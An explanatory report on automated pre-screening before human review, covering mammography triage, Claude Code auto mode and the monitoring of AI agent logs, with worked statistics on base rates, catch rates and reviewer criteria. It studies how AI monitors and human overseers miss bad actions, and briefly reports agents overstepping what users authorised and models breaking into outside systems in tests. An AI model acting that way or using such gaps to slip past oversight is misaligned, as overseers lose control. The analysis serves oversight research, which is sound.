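# Automated pre-screening before human review: how filtering changes what reviewers see and how they judge it

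## What two-stage review is and the terms needed to describe it

Two-stage review is a way of searching a large number of items for the few that are diseased, dangerous or otherwise bad. An automated classifier or monitor first examines every item and forwards any that look suspicious to people, who examine them and decide what to do about each one. Breast cancer screening programmes have tried it on mammograms. Companies that build AI agents use it to check what the agents do. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task on its own by running commands and editing files.

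Two-stage review is a form of human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system's operation and output and intervene when needed to reduce a risk. Supporting technology is optional in this framework, which gives the example of a warning system that alerts overseers when a measure goes out of bounds. Two-stage review requires supporting technology, because the pre-screening system determines what overseers can monitor.

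### The path of one item

The item under review might be a mammogram, a command an agent is about to run, or the log of an agent's finished session. It starts in the full stream, which is everything that arrives, both bad and harmless. The automated first stage gives it a score or a plain yes or no. If the stage gives a score, someone has chosen the level at which an item counts as suspicious.

An item above that level joins the queue, the set that people review. A reviewer either clears it or acts on it by recalling the woman for further tests, refusing the command or starting an investigation. An item below the level is unflagged, and no one reviews it. The woman gets a letter with a normal result, the command runs, or the log stays in storage.

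Three settings recur in this report. One is a breast cancer screening programme in Córdoba, Spain, where Elías-Cabot and colleagues ran a trial in which software read every mammogram first. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, low-risk exams were classed as normal by default, with no human reading, and the rest went to two readers who had AI support. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that radiologists read about one third of the exams.

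The coding setting is Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In its older mode, it asks the user for approval before it runs commands or changes files. In the newer "auto mode", a classifier checks risky actions before they happen. If it refuses one, the agent looks for a safer route, and the system stops and calls in the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*). Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

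The last setting is an AI developer that monitors its own staff's agents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a language model that read logs of internal Claude Code use and raised roughly 10,000 flags a week. A second classifier removed common kinds of false alarm, another tool summarised what remained, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. According to the rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report gives a figure of about 50 agent sessions a week for manual review.

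Of the two agent settings, auto mode stops a command before it runs, while log monitoring happens after the session has ended. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) points out that the monitor's score can arrive after colleagues have merged the agent's code. A reviewer of logs can limit damage or prevent a repeat, but usually cannot prevent the original action.

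The first stage is often several programs run in sequence. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes OpenAI's monitoring as starting with lightweight classifiers that examine a model's internal activity. A language model then reads the agent's recent work, and an investigating agent reconstructs events before an alert reaches a human responder. Fixed rules can also do part of the filtering. In auto mode, file reads and edits inside the user's project go ahead without a call to the classifier. However many automated steps there are, the whole chain counts as one first stage, because the reviewer's queue contains only what comes out at the end. An action is therefore unflagged whether a fixed rule allowed it or a classifier scored and passed it.

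### Measures, with 1,000 items

Suppose that 1,000 items arrive and 10 of them are truly bad. The numbers are invented and chosen to divide easily.

| | Flagged (the queue) | Unflagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly bad | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| All | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The base rate, called prevalence in medicine, is the share of items in a given set that are truly bad. In this table, it is 1% in the full stream (10 of 1,000), 8.3% in the queue (9 of 108) and about 0.1% among the unflagged items (1 of 892).

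The catch rate is the share of bad items that a stage flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. It is known as sensitivity in medicine and recall in machine learning. Some developers report its complement, the false-negative rate, which is the share of bad items that the stage misses. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that a stage flags, here 99 of 990, or 10%. In medical terms, it equals one minus specificity.

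Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly bad, here 9 of 108, or 8.3%. In medicine it is called positive predictive value. People often confuse it with the catch rate. In this example, eleven in twelve flags are wrong even though the classifier catches 90% of bad items and raises false alarms on only 10% of harmless ones, because harmless items outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1. The first stage's precision is also the queue's base rate, and it can be calculated from the stream's base rate and the classifier's catch and false alarm rates.

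The same measures apply to the human stage, but are calculated over the queue instead of the stream. Suppose the reviewer marks 8 of the 9 bad items as bad, along with 11 of the 99 harmless ones. Her catch rate is 89%, her false alarm rate is 11% and her precision is 42% (8 of 19). The two stages together catch 8 of the original 10 bad items, or 80%, which is the product of their catch rates (90% and 89%). The pipeline can therefore never catch a larger share of bad items than its first stage does.

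All of this assumes that someone eventually learns which items were bad. For a mammogram, a biopsy or a cancer diagnosis in the following years usually shows whether cancer was present. Agent actions have no equally reliable check. Anthropic collected 52 real examples of actions that overstepped what a user had authorised, taken from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. A catch rate computed on such a set covers only the kinds of bad action that people or monitors had already noticed.

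### Criterion and discriminability

One reviewer can have a higher catch rate than another because they are better at telling bad items from good ones, or because they are more willing to call an item bad. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that developed around tasks such as spotting radar signals, separates these two causes.

The theory assumes that each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is bad. For harmless items, this amount follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one. For bad items, it follows a curve of the same shape centred on a higher value. The distance between the two centres is the discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"). Unless d′ is very large, the curves overlap, so some harmless items look worse than some bad ones. The reviewer has to set a threshold, called the criterion, for how much evidence she requires before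 calling an item bad.

The catch rate is then the part of the bad items' curve that lies above the line, and the false alarm rate is the part of the harmless items' curve that lies above it. Both rates are observable, which makes it possible to work backwards:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance on the standard bell curve. For example, z of 50% is 0, and z of 84% is about 1. For the reviewer above, z of 89% is 1.22 and z of 11% is −1.22, so her d′ is 2.44. Her criterion is 1.22 standard deviations above the centre of the harmless curve, halfway between the two centres.

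If she lowers the line to 0.84 and changes nothing else, she catches 95% of the bad items and raises false alarms on 20% of the harmless ones. If she instead raises it to 1.64, she catches 79% of the bad items and raises false alarms on 5% of the harmless ones. Her d′ stays at 2.44, so she is no better or worse at telling bad items from harmless ones and has only traded one kind of error for the other. If her discriminability had improved, she would catch more bad items at the same false alarm rate. A rise in the catch rate therefore can't show that review has improved unless the false alarm rate is reported with it.

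### Filtering and marking

Software can help a reviewer in two ways that are easily confused. Filtering shows people only what the first stage forwards. Marking shows them everything and highlights the places the software identifies as suspicious. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, a 2026 article on breast imaging, mentions both among the uses of AI, as the triage of screening exams by risk of malignancy and as computer-aided detection, the established name for software that highlights suspicious findings on an image.

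Marking and filtering have different consequences when the software makes a mistake. If marking software fails to highlight a tumour, the radiologist still sees the image and may find the tumour herself, depending on how much she has come to rely on the marks. If filtering software misses the same tumour, nobody opens the image, so no radiologist has a chance to find it. Filtering also changes the mix of items a reviewer sees over a working day, whereas a radiologist who reads every exam in a screening programme sees the programme's own base rate, with or without marks.

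Much of the older radiology evidence concerns marking and applies only partly to filtering. It bears on how people treat a machine's opinion about an item in front of them. This is still relevant in a filtered queue, where inclusion is itself a kind of mark to a reviewer who knows that the software found every item suspicious. But a study in which radiologists read every image cannot measure what is missed when unflagged images go unread. Marks also don't reproduce the effect of a higher base rate on the reader.

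Working systems often combine the two. In Córdoba the software first removed the low-risk exams and then supported the radiologists on those that remained. Anthropic's log reviewers work from summaries, which are a form of marking inside a filtered item because they direct attention to some steps in a long session and away from others. In a large Swedish trial, described in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, the software sent low-risk exams to one radiologist and high-risk exams to two, and it also offered detection support. A radiologist still saw every exam, so this was sorting without filtering. But if radiologists read the two groups separately, sorting can still give them one list with a higher proportion of cancers than the other.

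### Why organisations filter, and what could go wrong

The most obvious reason to filter is that human attention is scarce. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, which *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes as a growing strain amid a worldwide shortage of qualified radiologists. The volumes are far larger with AI agents. When Anthropic searched for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests, a first automated pass narrowed roughly 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which a Claude model then checked in a second pass. Reading those 9.2 million at one minute each would take one person more than 75 years of full-time work. Even after filtering, someone still has to deal with the flags. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, compare this to cybersecurity, where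 analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false.

People are also poor at detecting rare events, so filtering would help even if reviewers were plentiful. Someone who has cleared several hundred harmless items in a row tends to expect another. Anthropic's explanation for its employees' weak checking of agent commands was that users are not very cautious because almost none of the commands turn out to be malicious. A queue in which one item in twelve is bad gives a reviewer more reason to stay alert than a stream in which one in a hundred is.

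Reviewers tend to miss more bad items when bad items are rare and to raise more false alarms when they are common, a pattern psychologists call the prevalence effect. Because filtering changes the mix, a reviewer moved from the full stream to the queue may shift her criterion without intending to or noticing. The shift may be welcome if a missed item does far more harm than a false alarm. But catch rates and false alarm rates measured on unfiltered items may not describe the same reviewer's performance on a filtered queue, so an organisation that used them to plan its staffing or safety margins could be relying on the wrong figures.

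The other worry concerns the unflagged items. A reviewer can correct a false alarm by the first stage after spending some time on it, but nobody reviews the bad items that the first stage misses. The table has one such miss among the 892 unopened items, and reviewers could not catch it however skilled they were or whatever criterion they used.

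## How a filter raises the base rate and changes the mix of cases

A first stage raises the base rate because it forwards a larger share of the bad items than of the harmless ones. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the rise. It is easiest to apply to odds, which here are the ratio of bad items to harmless ones. A stream with one bad item per thousand has odds of 1 to 999.

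### The odds formula

The first stage keeps a fraction of the bad items equal to its catch rate, and a fraction of the harmless items equal to its false alarm rate. So:

odds in the queue = odds in the stream × (catch rate ÷ false alarm rate)

The term in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Doctors use the same formula to interpret a positive test. They multiply the odds of disease before the test by the likelihood ratio, then convert the result to a probability (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*). Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a share.

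Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the first stage has a 95% catch rate and a 1% false alarm rate. Before filtering, the odds that an action is harmful are 100 to 99,900, or about 0.001. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 95 gives odds of about 0.095 in the queue, which is a base rate of 0.095 ÷ 1.095, or 8.7%. Counting gives the same answer, because 95 harmful and 999 harmless actions reach the queue, and 95 ÷ 1,094 is 8.7%.

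The queue is about a hundredth the size of the stream, and its base rate is 87 times as high. Five of the 98,906 unflagged actions are harmful, or about one in 20,000.

Reviewers still see more than ten harmless actions for every harmful one. A better catch rate would barely change that. Catching all 100 harmful actions would raise the queue's base rate only to 9.1%, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 16%. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, calculates how accurate a classifier must be for half of its flags to be right. At a base rate of 1%, it must be 99 times as likely to flag a bad item as a harmless one. At the example's base rate of 0.1%, it must be 999 times as likely, so a first stage that catches 95% of harmful actions would need a false alarm rate no higher than about 0.1%.

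The formula also works for a chain of stages. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* describes how the probability after one test becomes the starting probability for the next. The reviewer in the example starts from odds of 95 to 999, which are then multiplied by her own likelihood ratio. That ratio has to come from her performance on the queue, which can differ greatly from her performance on the full stream.

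### Which harmless items reach the reviewer

The 999 harmless actions in the queue are not a random sample of the 99,900 in the stream. Listing the files in a project folder is plainly harmless. Deleting a directory at the user's request is also harmless, but it looks alarming to anyone who hasn't read the request. Suppose 98,900 of the harmless actions are plainly harmless and 1,000 look alarming, and the first stage forwards 0.1% of the plainly harmless ones and 90% of the alarming-looking ones. Its overall false alarm rate is still 1%.

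Now take a reviewer who wrongly flags 30% of the alarming-looking actions and never flags a plain one.

| Harmless actions | In the stream | In the queue | Reviewer's false alarms on the stream | Reviewer's false alarms on the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98,900 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Alarming-looking | 1,000 | 900 | 300 | 270 |
| All | 99,900 | 999 | 300 (0.3%) | 270 (27%) |

The reviewer's false alarm rate is 90 times as high in the filtered queue, even though she treats each action exactly as she did before. The rate rises because the filter has removed the plain actions, which made up 99% of the harmless ones and gave her nearly all her easy correct answers.

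A reviewer's d′ and criterion are calculated relative to the harmless actions she sees, so a filter that changes those actions can change both measures even when her judgement stays the same. If we use these rates and assume she catches 80% of harmful actions in both settings, her d′ is 3.59 on the full stream and 1.45 in the queue. Her criterion falls from 2.75 to 0.61 standard deviations above the centre of the harmless curve. These drops would wrongly suggest that she had become much worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones and much quicker to call an action harmful.

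An organisation would have to compare the reviewer's decisions on the same kinds of item in both settings to find a real shift in her criterion. In this example, she flags 30% of alarming-looking actions with or without the filter. If she flagged 40% of them in the filtered queue, the change in mix could not explain the increase.

Medical researchers call this dependence on the mix of patients the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical family doctor who wants to use a test for bacterial infection. In a study that compared hospital patients who had the infection with orthopaedic patients who didn't, the test's sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. In a study of the general population, they were 72% and 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients have the infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection using the first study's figures and 50%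 using the second's. Correcting only for the base rate would not close that gap, because both calculations already use the same 10%.

They also describe a "referral filter". When family doctors send only suspicious cases to a specialist, a test's sensitivity rises and its specificity falls among those patients, even though the test is the same. Large collections of studies give this pattern mixed support. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*. Studies in the highest quarter for prevalence had 47% higher odds of detecting a true case and 53% lower odds of correctly clearing a healthy person than those in the lowest quarter.

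Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, studied referral directly, and none of their 13 tests followed the expected pattern. Seven had higher catch rates and higher false alarm rates before referral, the reverse of what the referral filter predicts. Family doctors may read symptoms of cancer more cautiously than specialists do, and influenza was more common before referral. The data could not separate such causes from case mix. The far larger Murad analysis has the same difficulty, since severity of disease and doctors' thresholds can both change along with prevalence. Neither study involved an automated filter. Both are good evidence that error rates measured in one setting don't apply reliably in another, but they are little help in predicting whether a given reviewer's rates will rise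 or fall.

Filtering can also change the mix of bad items. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled a radiologist reading mammograms with computer marks. In their illustrative figures, the reader misses 14% of easy cancers and about 60% of difficult ones, so the overall miss rate is 23.5% if a fifth of the cancers are difficult and 18.9% if a tenth are. A first stage that mostly misses subtle harmful actions would likewise make the reviewer look more accurate, because it would leave her with the obvious ones. The model also allows that a large change in prevalence may alter how often readers fail on each kind of case.

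### What the whole system catches

As in the 1,000-item example, the two stages' catch rates multiply:

system's catch rate = first stage's catch rate × reviewer's catch rate in the queue

If the reviewer catches 80% of the 95 harmful actions in her queue, the system catches 76 of the original 100. This calculation holds however the two stages' errors are related, as long as the 80% is measured on cases in the queue.

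Filtering catches more than unfiltered review only if the filter's catch rate times the reviewer's catch rate in the queue exceeds the catch rate she would have had on the full stream. Her catch rate therefore has to rise by a factor of more than one divided by the filter's catch rate. In the example, that factor is 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, so a reviewer who would catch 80% on the full stream has to catch more than 84.2% in the queue.

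| First stage's catch rate | Factor needed to break even | Rate needed in the queue, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.01 | 80.8% |
| 95% | 1.05 | 84.2% |
| 90% | 1.11 | 88.9% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 100% |
| 70% | 1.43 | Impossible |

*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) simulates the situation in the last row for COVID-19 testing. A rapid test with 70% sensitivity screens 100,000 people, 50 of them infected, and only those who test positive go on to a laboratory test with 90% sensitivity. The laboratory processes 3,034 samples instead of 100,000, and false positives fall from 1,999 to 60. But the two tests together find only 32 infected people, against 45 for the laboratory test alone. A better laboratory test could not make up the difference, because the rapid test has already missed 15 of the 50.

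A rise in the reviewer's catch rate may also come from the mix alone. Suppose the five harmful actions that the first stage lets through are all ones she would have missed anyway. She then catches 80 of the 95 in her queue, or 84.2%, which is the break-even rate, without catching any action she would have missed before. A change of mix alone can therefore bring the system's total catch up to that of unfiltered review, but not above it. To exceed it, the reviewer has to catch actions she would have missed in the full stream, whether because she is more alert, has more time for each one or demands less evidence. How far she should relax her criterion is a separate question that depends on how serious each kind of error is.

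The comparison assumes that someone could review everything. At a minute per action, reviewing all 100,000 actions takes about 1,670 hours, while reviewing the filtered queue takes 18. If the company can pay for only 18 hours, its alternative to the filter is a random sample of about 1,094 actions, which would contain roughly one harmful action, far fewer than the filtered queue would. The break-even condition therefore matters more in breast screening, where radiologists can and do read every exam, than for agent logs, where full human review is rarely feasible.

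### When both stages find the same cases hard

An organisation planning a filter often knows how its reviewers perform on unfiltered items. Multiplying their rates by the filter's rates is correct only if the two stages' errors are independent, meaning that reviewers are no more likely to misjudge an item the filter misjudged than any other item of its kind. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that medical researchers commonly assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers don't usually report how their tests depend on each other.

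For harmful actions in the example, the shortcut causes little error. It gives an estimate of 95% × 80%, or 76 of the 100 caught by the system. If the reviewer's judgement of each action doesn't change, the true figure is between 75 and 80, depending on how many of the first stage's five misses she would have caught.

For harmless actions, the shortcut is badly wrong. It multiplies 1% by 0.3% and predicts three false alarms, but the actual number is 270, because the same alarming-looking actions fool both the first stage and the reviewer. With 76 harmful actions caught, a manager using the shortcut would expect 79 reports from the reviewer, 96% of them correct, but would get 346, with only 22% correct.

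The exact calculation adds a covariance, a term for how far the two stages' errors go together. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives the formula:

system's false alarm rate = product of the two overall rates + covariance

The same formula applies to catch rates. When harmless items fall into two groups, the covariance is the product of four numbers: the difference between the first stage's rates on the two groups, the difference between the reviewer's rates on them, and each group's share of the harmless items. In the example, this is 0.899 × 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.267%. Adding the 0.003% from the shortcut gives the true rate of 0.27%.

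The example is close to a worst case. Wang, Dendukuri and Joseph (2016), in *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies*, found that a two-way split with a very strong effect on both tests produces the largest possible covariance. In their simulations, ignoring the dependence generally caused only a small bias in estimates of test accuracy when the effects were moderate.

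Human reviewers and classifiers find some of the same cases difficult. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that the lesions radiologists find difficult in screening mammograms are also difficult for AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared people with language models on AI safety judgements. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, where zero would mean no overlap beyond chance and one would mean identical errors. The correlation between two different models' errors was 0.60. It is therefore unsafe to assume that human and model errors are independent in this kind of work, though these figures come from people and models judging the same cases, not from a filtered queue.

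The overlap between the items people got right and those the model got right was also far from complete. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and the model 65.3%, but at least one of the two was right on 78% to 79% of items. A filter loses part of that difference because reviewers never see the cases it removes. The loss is larger when reviewers are good at spotting what the filter misses than when they miss the same cases.

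### A queue of radio signals

Radio astronomers use a system called V-FASTR to search data from the Very Long Baseline Array for bursts of radio waves lasting around a millisecond. Reviewers used to examine all of its candidate signals. *A Machine Learning Classifier for Fast Radio Burst Detection at the VLBA* (Wagstaff, Tang and colleagues, 2016) describes a classifier that hides candidates it labels, with at least 90% confidence, as interference or pulses from a known pulsar. The classifier left reviewers with 10% to 20% of the candidates.

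If the classifier hid nothing of interest, the share of interesting candidates should have risen five- to tenfold. Reviewers' estimates of that share rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%. These are averages from a survey of six people, taken in 2013 and again in 2015, and the team had redesigned the review website in between. Reviewers also used their own judgment about what was "interesting", and their standards may have risen as the dull candidates disappeared. The system had not yet found a new burst, so there was no true base rate to compare with their estimates. The classifier's high measured accuracy does not rule out that it hid some interesting signals, because the test set contained only candidates that reviewers had tagged as pulsars or interference.

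The survey supports the direction of the arithmetic but not its size. Reviewers also reported spending 10.2 seconds on each candidate, up from 5.4, which is consistent with a change in the mix of cases. Wagstaff and colleagues suggest that the remaining candidates needed more thought. Total reviewing time halved, from 32 to 16 minutes a week, partly because a policy change sent fewer observing jobs through the system. A team that plans its reviewing time using the old time per item will probably set aside too little.

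## How reviewers move their threshold when bad items become more common

A reviewer who knows that bad items have become more common has good reason to call an item bad on weaker evidence. A vague dark shape in an X-ray of a suitcase is probably harmless if one bag in a thousand holds a weapon, but it justifies opening the bag if one in two does. Signal detection theory specifies how far an ideal reviewer would lower her threshold. Real reviewers usually lower theirs too, though in some conditions they raise it.

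### The ideal criterion

In the two-curve model introduced earlier, the likelihood ratio for a given amount of evidence x is the height of the bad items' curve at x divided by the height of the harmless items' curve:

likelihood ratio = e^(d′x − d′²/2)

It rises steadily with x. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of her errors as low as possible should call an item bad whenever

likelihood ratio ≥ odds against a bad item × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

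At exactly this point, the expected cost of wrongly flagging the item equals the expected cost of wrongly clearing it. Solving for x gives the position of the criterion:

criterion = d′/2 + ln(required likelihood ratio) ÷ d′

Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2 and weighs misses and false alarms equally. If 1% of items are bad, the odds against an item being bad are 99 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 99 is 4.6. Dividing that by d′ gives 2.3, and adding half of d′ puts her criterion 3.3 standard deviations above the centre of the harmless curve. That is 1.3 above the centre of the bad items' curve, so she catches only 10% of bad items.

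| Base rate | Criterion (equal costs) | Catch rate (equal costs) | False alarm rate (equal costs) | Catch rate (a miss costs 10 times as much) | False alarm rate (a miss costs 10 times as much) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% | 44% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% | 85% | 17% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 98% | 56% |

If 1% of items are bad and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the ideal reviewer misses nine bad items in ten. On 10,000 items she makes about 95 errors, hardly fewer than the 100 she would make by clearing everything without looking. This strategy is rarely ideal when reviewers are looking for cancers or weapons, because a miss is then usually worse than a false alarm.

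Making misses ten times as bad has almost the same effect as raising the base rate from 1% to 10%, because both divide the required likelihood ratio by about ten. An organisation that wants its reviewers to flag more readily could therefore filter the stream or convince them that misses are serious. At a base rate of 1%, a miss would have to be 99 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the criterion that suits a base rate of 50% when both errors are equally bad.

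In the earlier example of 100,000 agent actions, the filter multiplied the odds of harm by 95. With a d′ of 2, the ideal criterion would fall by ln(95) ÷ 2, or 2.3 standard deviations, if the two curves stayed where they were. But the harmless actions that reach a queue tend to look alarming, which moves their curve towards the curve for harmful actions. If a classifier flags every command that deletes files, a reviewer who can see that a command deletes files learns nothing more from the flag, and lowering her criterion because of it would count the same evidence twice. She should lower it only to the extent that the flag gives her information she doesn't already have.

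### Rare targets in the laboratory

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner compared common and rare targets in an artificial baggage-screening task (*Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, 2005). When the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, 2025).

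In 2007, Wolfe and other colleagues followed this with a study in which untrained volunteers searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. The same threat objects appeared at base rates of 50% and 2%, which Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* illustrates as 20 threats in 40 bags and 20 in 1,000. Misses again rose considerably at the lower rate. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) attribute the rise mainly to a change of criterion, meaning that volunteers were less willing to call an ambiguous shape a weapon. False alarms fell as misses rose, and d′ stayed about the same.

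A filter makes bad items more common among those reviewers see. Wolfe and Van Wert tested the effect of common threats in 2010, in a study whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection*. Searchers raised more false alarms when 98% of bags held a threat. In a second experiment, the share of bags with threats rose and fell smoothly over 1,000 trials. The searchers' criterion (their threshold for reporting a threat) changed with it, but d′ (their ability to tell threats from harmless bags) did not.

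The largest summary of this work, the meta-analysis *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), pooled 62 comparisons of a low base rate (1% to 30%) with a medium one (40% to 60%), drawn from 29 publications. On average, people's criterion was 1.80 standard deviations stricter at the low rate, measured against the spread between participants. The difference in d′ was 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so 1.80 may be too high, although Caruso and colleagues think differences in experimental design are the likelier explanation.

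These comparisons differ greatly from what most filters do. Most of the low rates were between 2% and 5%, and the medium rate was usually around 50%. The filter in the example raises the base rate from 0.1% to 8.7%, so its "high" rate would count as low in the meta-analysis. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion moved more when the gap in percentage points was wider. If people respond to percentage points, a rise of under nine points may affect them only slightly. If they respond to odds, as the ideal reviewer does, the filter's 95-fold increase in the odds should affect them more than a move from 2% to 50%, which raises the odds 49-fold. We can't tell from the pooled experiments which is right, because none of them compared two low rates.

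### Stopping the search early

Someone searching a mammogram or a suitcase decides whether each suspicious spot is a target and when to stop looking and clear the whole image. The criterion applies to the first decision, and Wolfe and Van Wert's model gives the second a separate "quitting threshold". People stop sooner when targets are rare. When targets were in 98% of bags, searchers took much longer than usual to declare a bag safe.

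The two kinds of miss need different remedies. A lower criterion might have helped a searcher who looked straight at a knife and took it for a pen, but it would not help her find a knife she never looked at. Researchers need eye tracking to tell the two causes apart. Catch and false alarm rates for whole images can't easily separate them, because someone who inspects fewer spots also has fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

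Expectation alone can change how long experts spend on an image. Reed, Ryan and colleagues, in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, had 22 experienced radiologists read the same 30 chest images twice. Half the images were abnormal, but the researchers told the radiologists to expect different numbers of abnormal ones. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reanalysed this study and a similar one. Radiologists who expected 9 abnormal images in 30 spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image, while those who expected 22 spent 17 to 18 seconds. An organisation that tells reviewers their queue contains many bad items should therefore expect them to read more slowly, even if the items are no harder.

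In easy laboratory tasks, some misses happen only because people who have pressed "no" hundreds of times press it again by mistake, and these disappear if people can correct their last answer. In realistic baggage searches, most of the extra misses that occur when targets are rare remain even when people can make corrections. A newer explanation, from *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), is that searchers' minds wander more often when targets are rare. If so, a filtered queue could reduce misses by holding reviewers' attention, without necessarily increasing false alarms.

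### Expert mammogram readers at work

Most of these experiments used students or other volunteers. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested specialist radiologists during their ordinary work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the regular screening workload of a hospital practice with 14 breast radiologists. This raised the proportion of cancer cases only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing that they were in a study.

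The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Their false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

A change of criterion explains only part of this. The pooled rates give a d′ of 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the laboratory. If d′ had stayed at 1.37, the rise in false alarms from 20% to 27% would have cut misses from 30% to about 23%, not to the observed 12%. The rest of the improvement may have come from longer searching, from reading without clinical interruptions, or from chance, since there were only 50 cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely cause because the radiologists had more reason to try hard when they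 believed the patients were real.

The two settings differed in more than the base rate. Evans and colleagues could not raise the rate to 50% in a working clinic without the radiologists noticing, and a laboratory session with a rate near 1% would have required thousands of normal mammograms. They suggest inserting cases at the follow-up stage, where doctors examine women recalled from screening and cancer is much more common. That would come closer to testing a filtered queue, because readers at both stages would be doing their real jobs.

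### No effect, and the opposite effect

Some laboratory studies of radiologists found that prevalence made no difference to accuracy. In 2003, Gur and colleagues reported that prevalence did not change the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This measure of overall accuracy is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Reed's study also found no evidence that expectations affected radiologists' skill in interpreting images, according to Health Imaging's *Radiology*.

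These results conflict with the prevalence effect less than they seem to, because the area under the curve measures how well readers rank images, not where they set their threshold. With a d′ of 2, the area is 92% whether the reader catches 10% of bad items or 84%. In *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007) reanalyzed data from a study with 14 readers to see whether prevalence had changed their confidence ratings. Evans and colleagues describe the reanalysis as showing a change consistent with a shift in criterion. Radiologists may therefore miss a different proportion of cancers when the base rate changes, even if the area under the curve stays the same.

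*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) is harder to reconcile with the rest, because it found that people widened a category as its members became rare, rather than becoming stricter. In a series of experiments, people saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue and judged whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare after the first 200, people began to call some purple dots blue. This happened even when they were warned that blue dots would become rarer or were paid to be consistent.

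The same thing happened with threatening faces and with proposals for scientific studies. Participants acting as members of an ethics board read 240 proposals, and they rejected more of the ambiguous ones as clearly unethical proposals became rarer. Judging an agent's action is more like judging a proposal than like finding a knife in a suitcase, because people have to decide what counts as bad as well as whether it is there.

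Levari and colleagues also ran the colour experiment with blue dots becoming more common, as harmful items do in a filtered queue. People then called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. A reviewer who behaved this way would see so many plainly harmful actions that a doubtful one would look mild by comparison, and she would clear it. The baggage experiments lead to the opposite prediction, but the evidence for this effect comes from a single study with coloured dots.

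### What feedback does

Participants in Levari's experiments never learned whether their answers were correct, whereas participants in many of the search experiments got feedback after every trial. Lyu and colleagues tested whether this explained the difference in results. Their participants judged whether dots ranging from purple to blue were blue, with feedback in one condition and without it in the other. Half of the first 200 dots in each condition were blue, but only 10% of the next 400 were. Once blue dots were rare, participants became stricter about calling a dot blue if they got feedback and more lenient if they didn't. Their d′ hardly changed in either condition.

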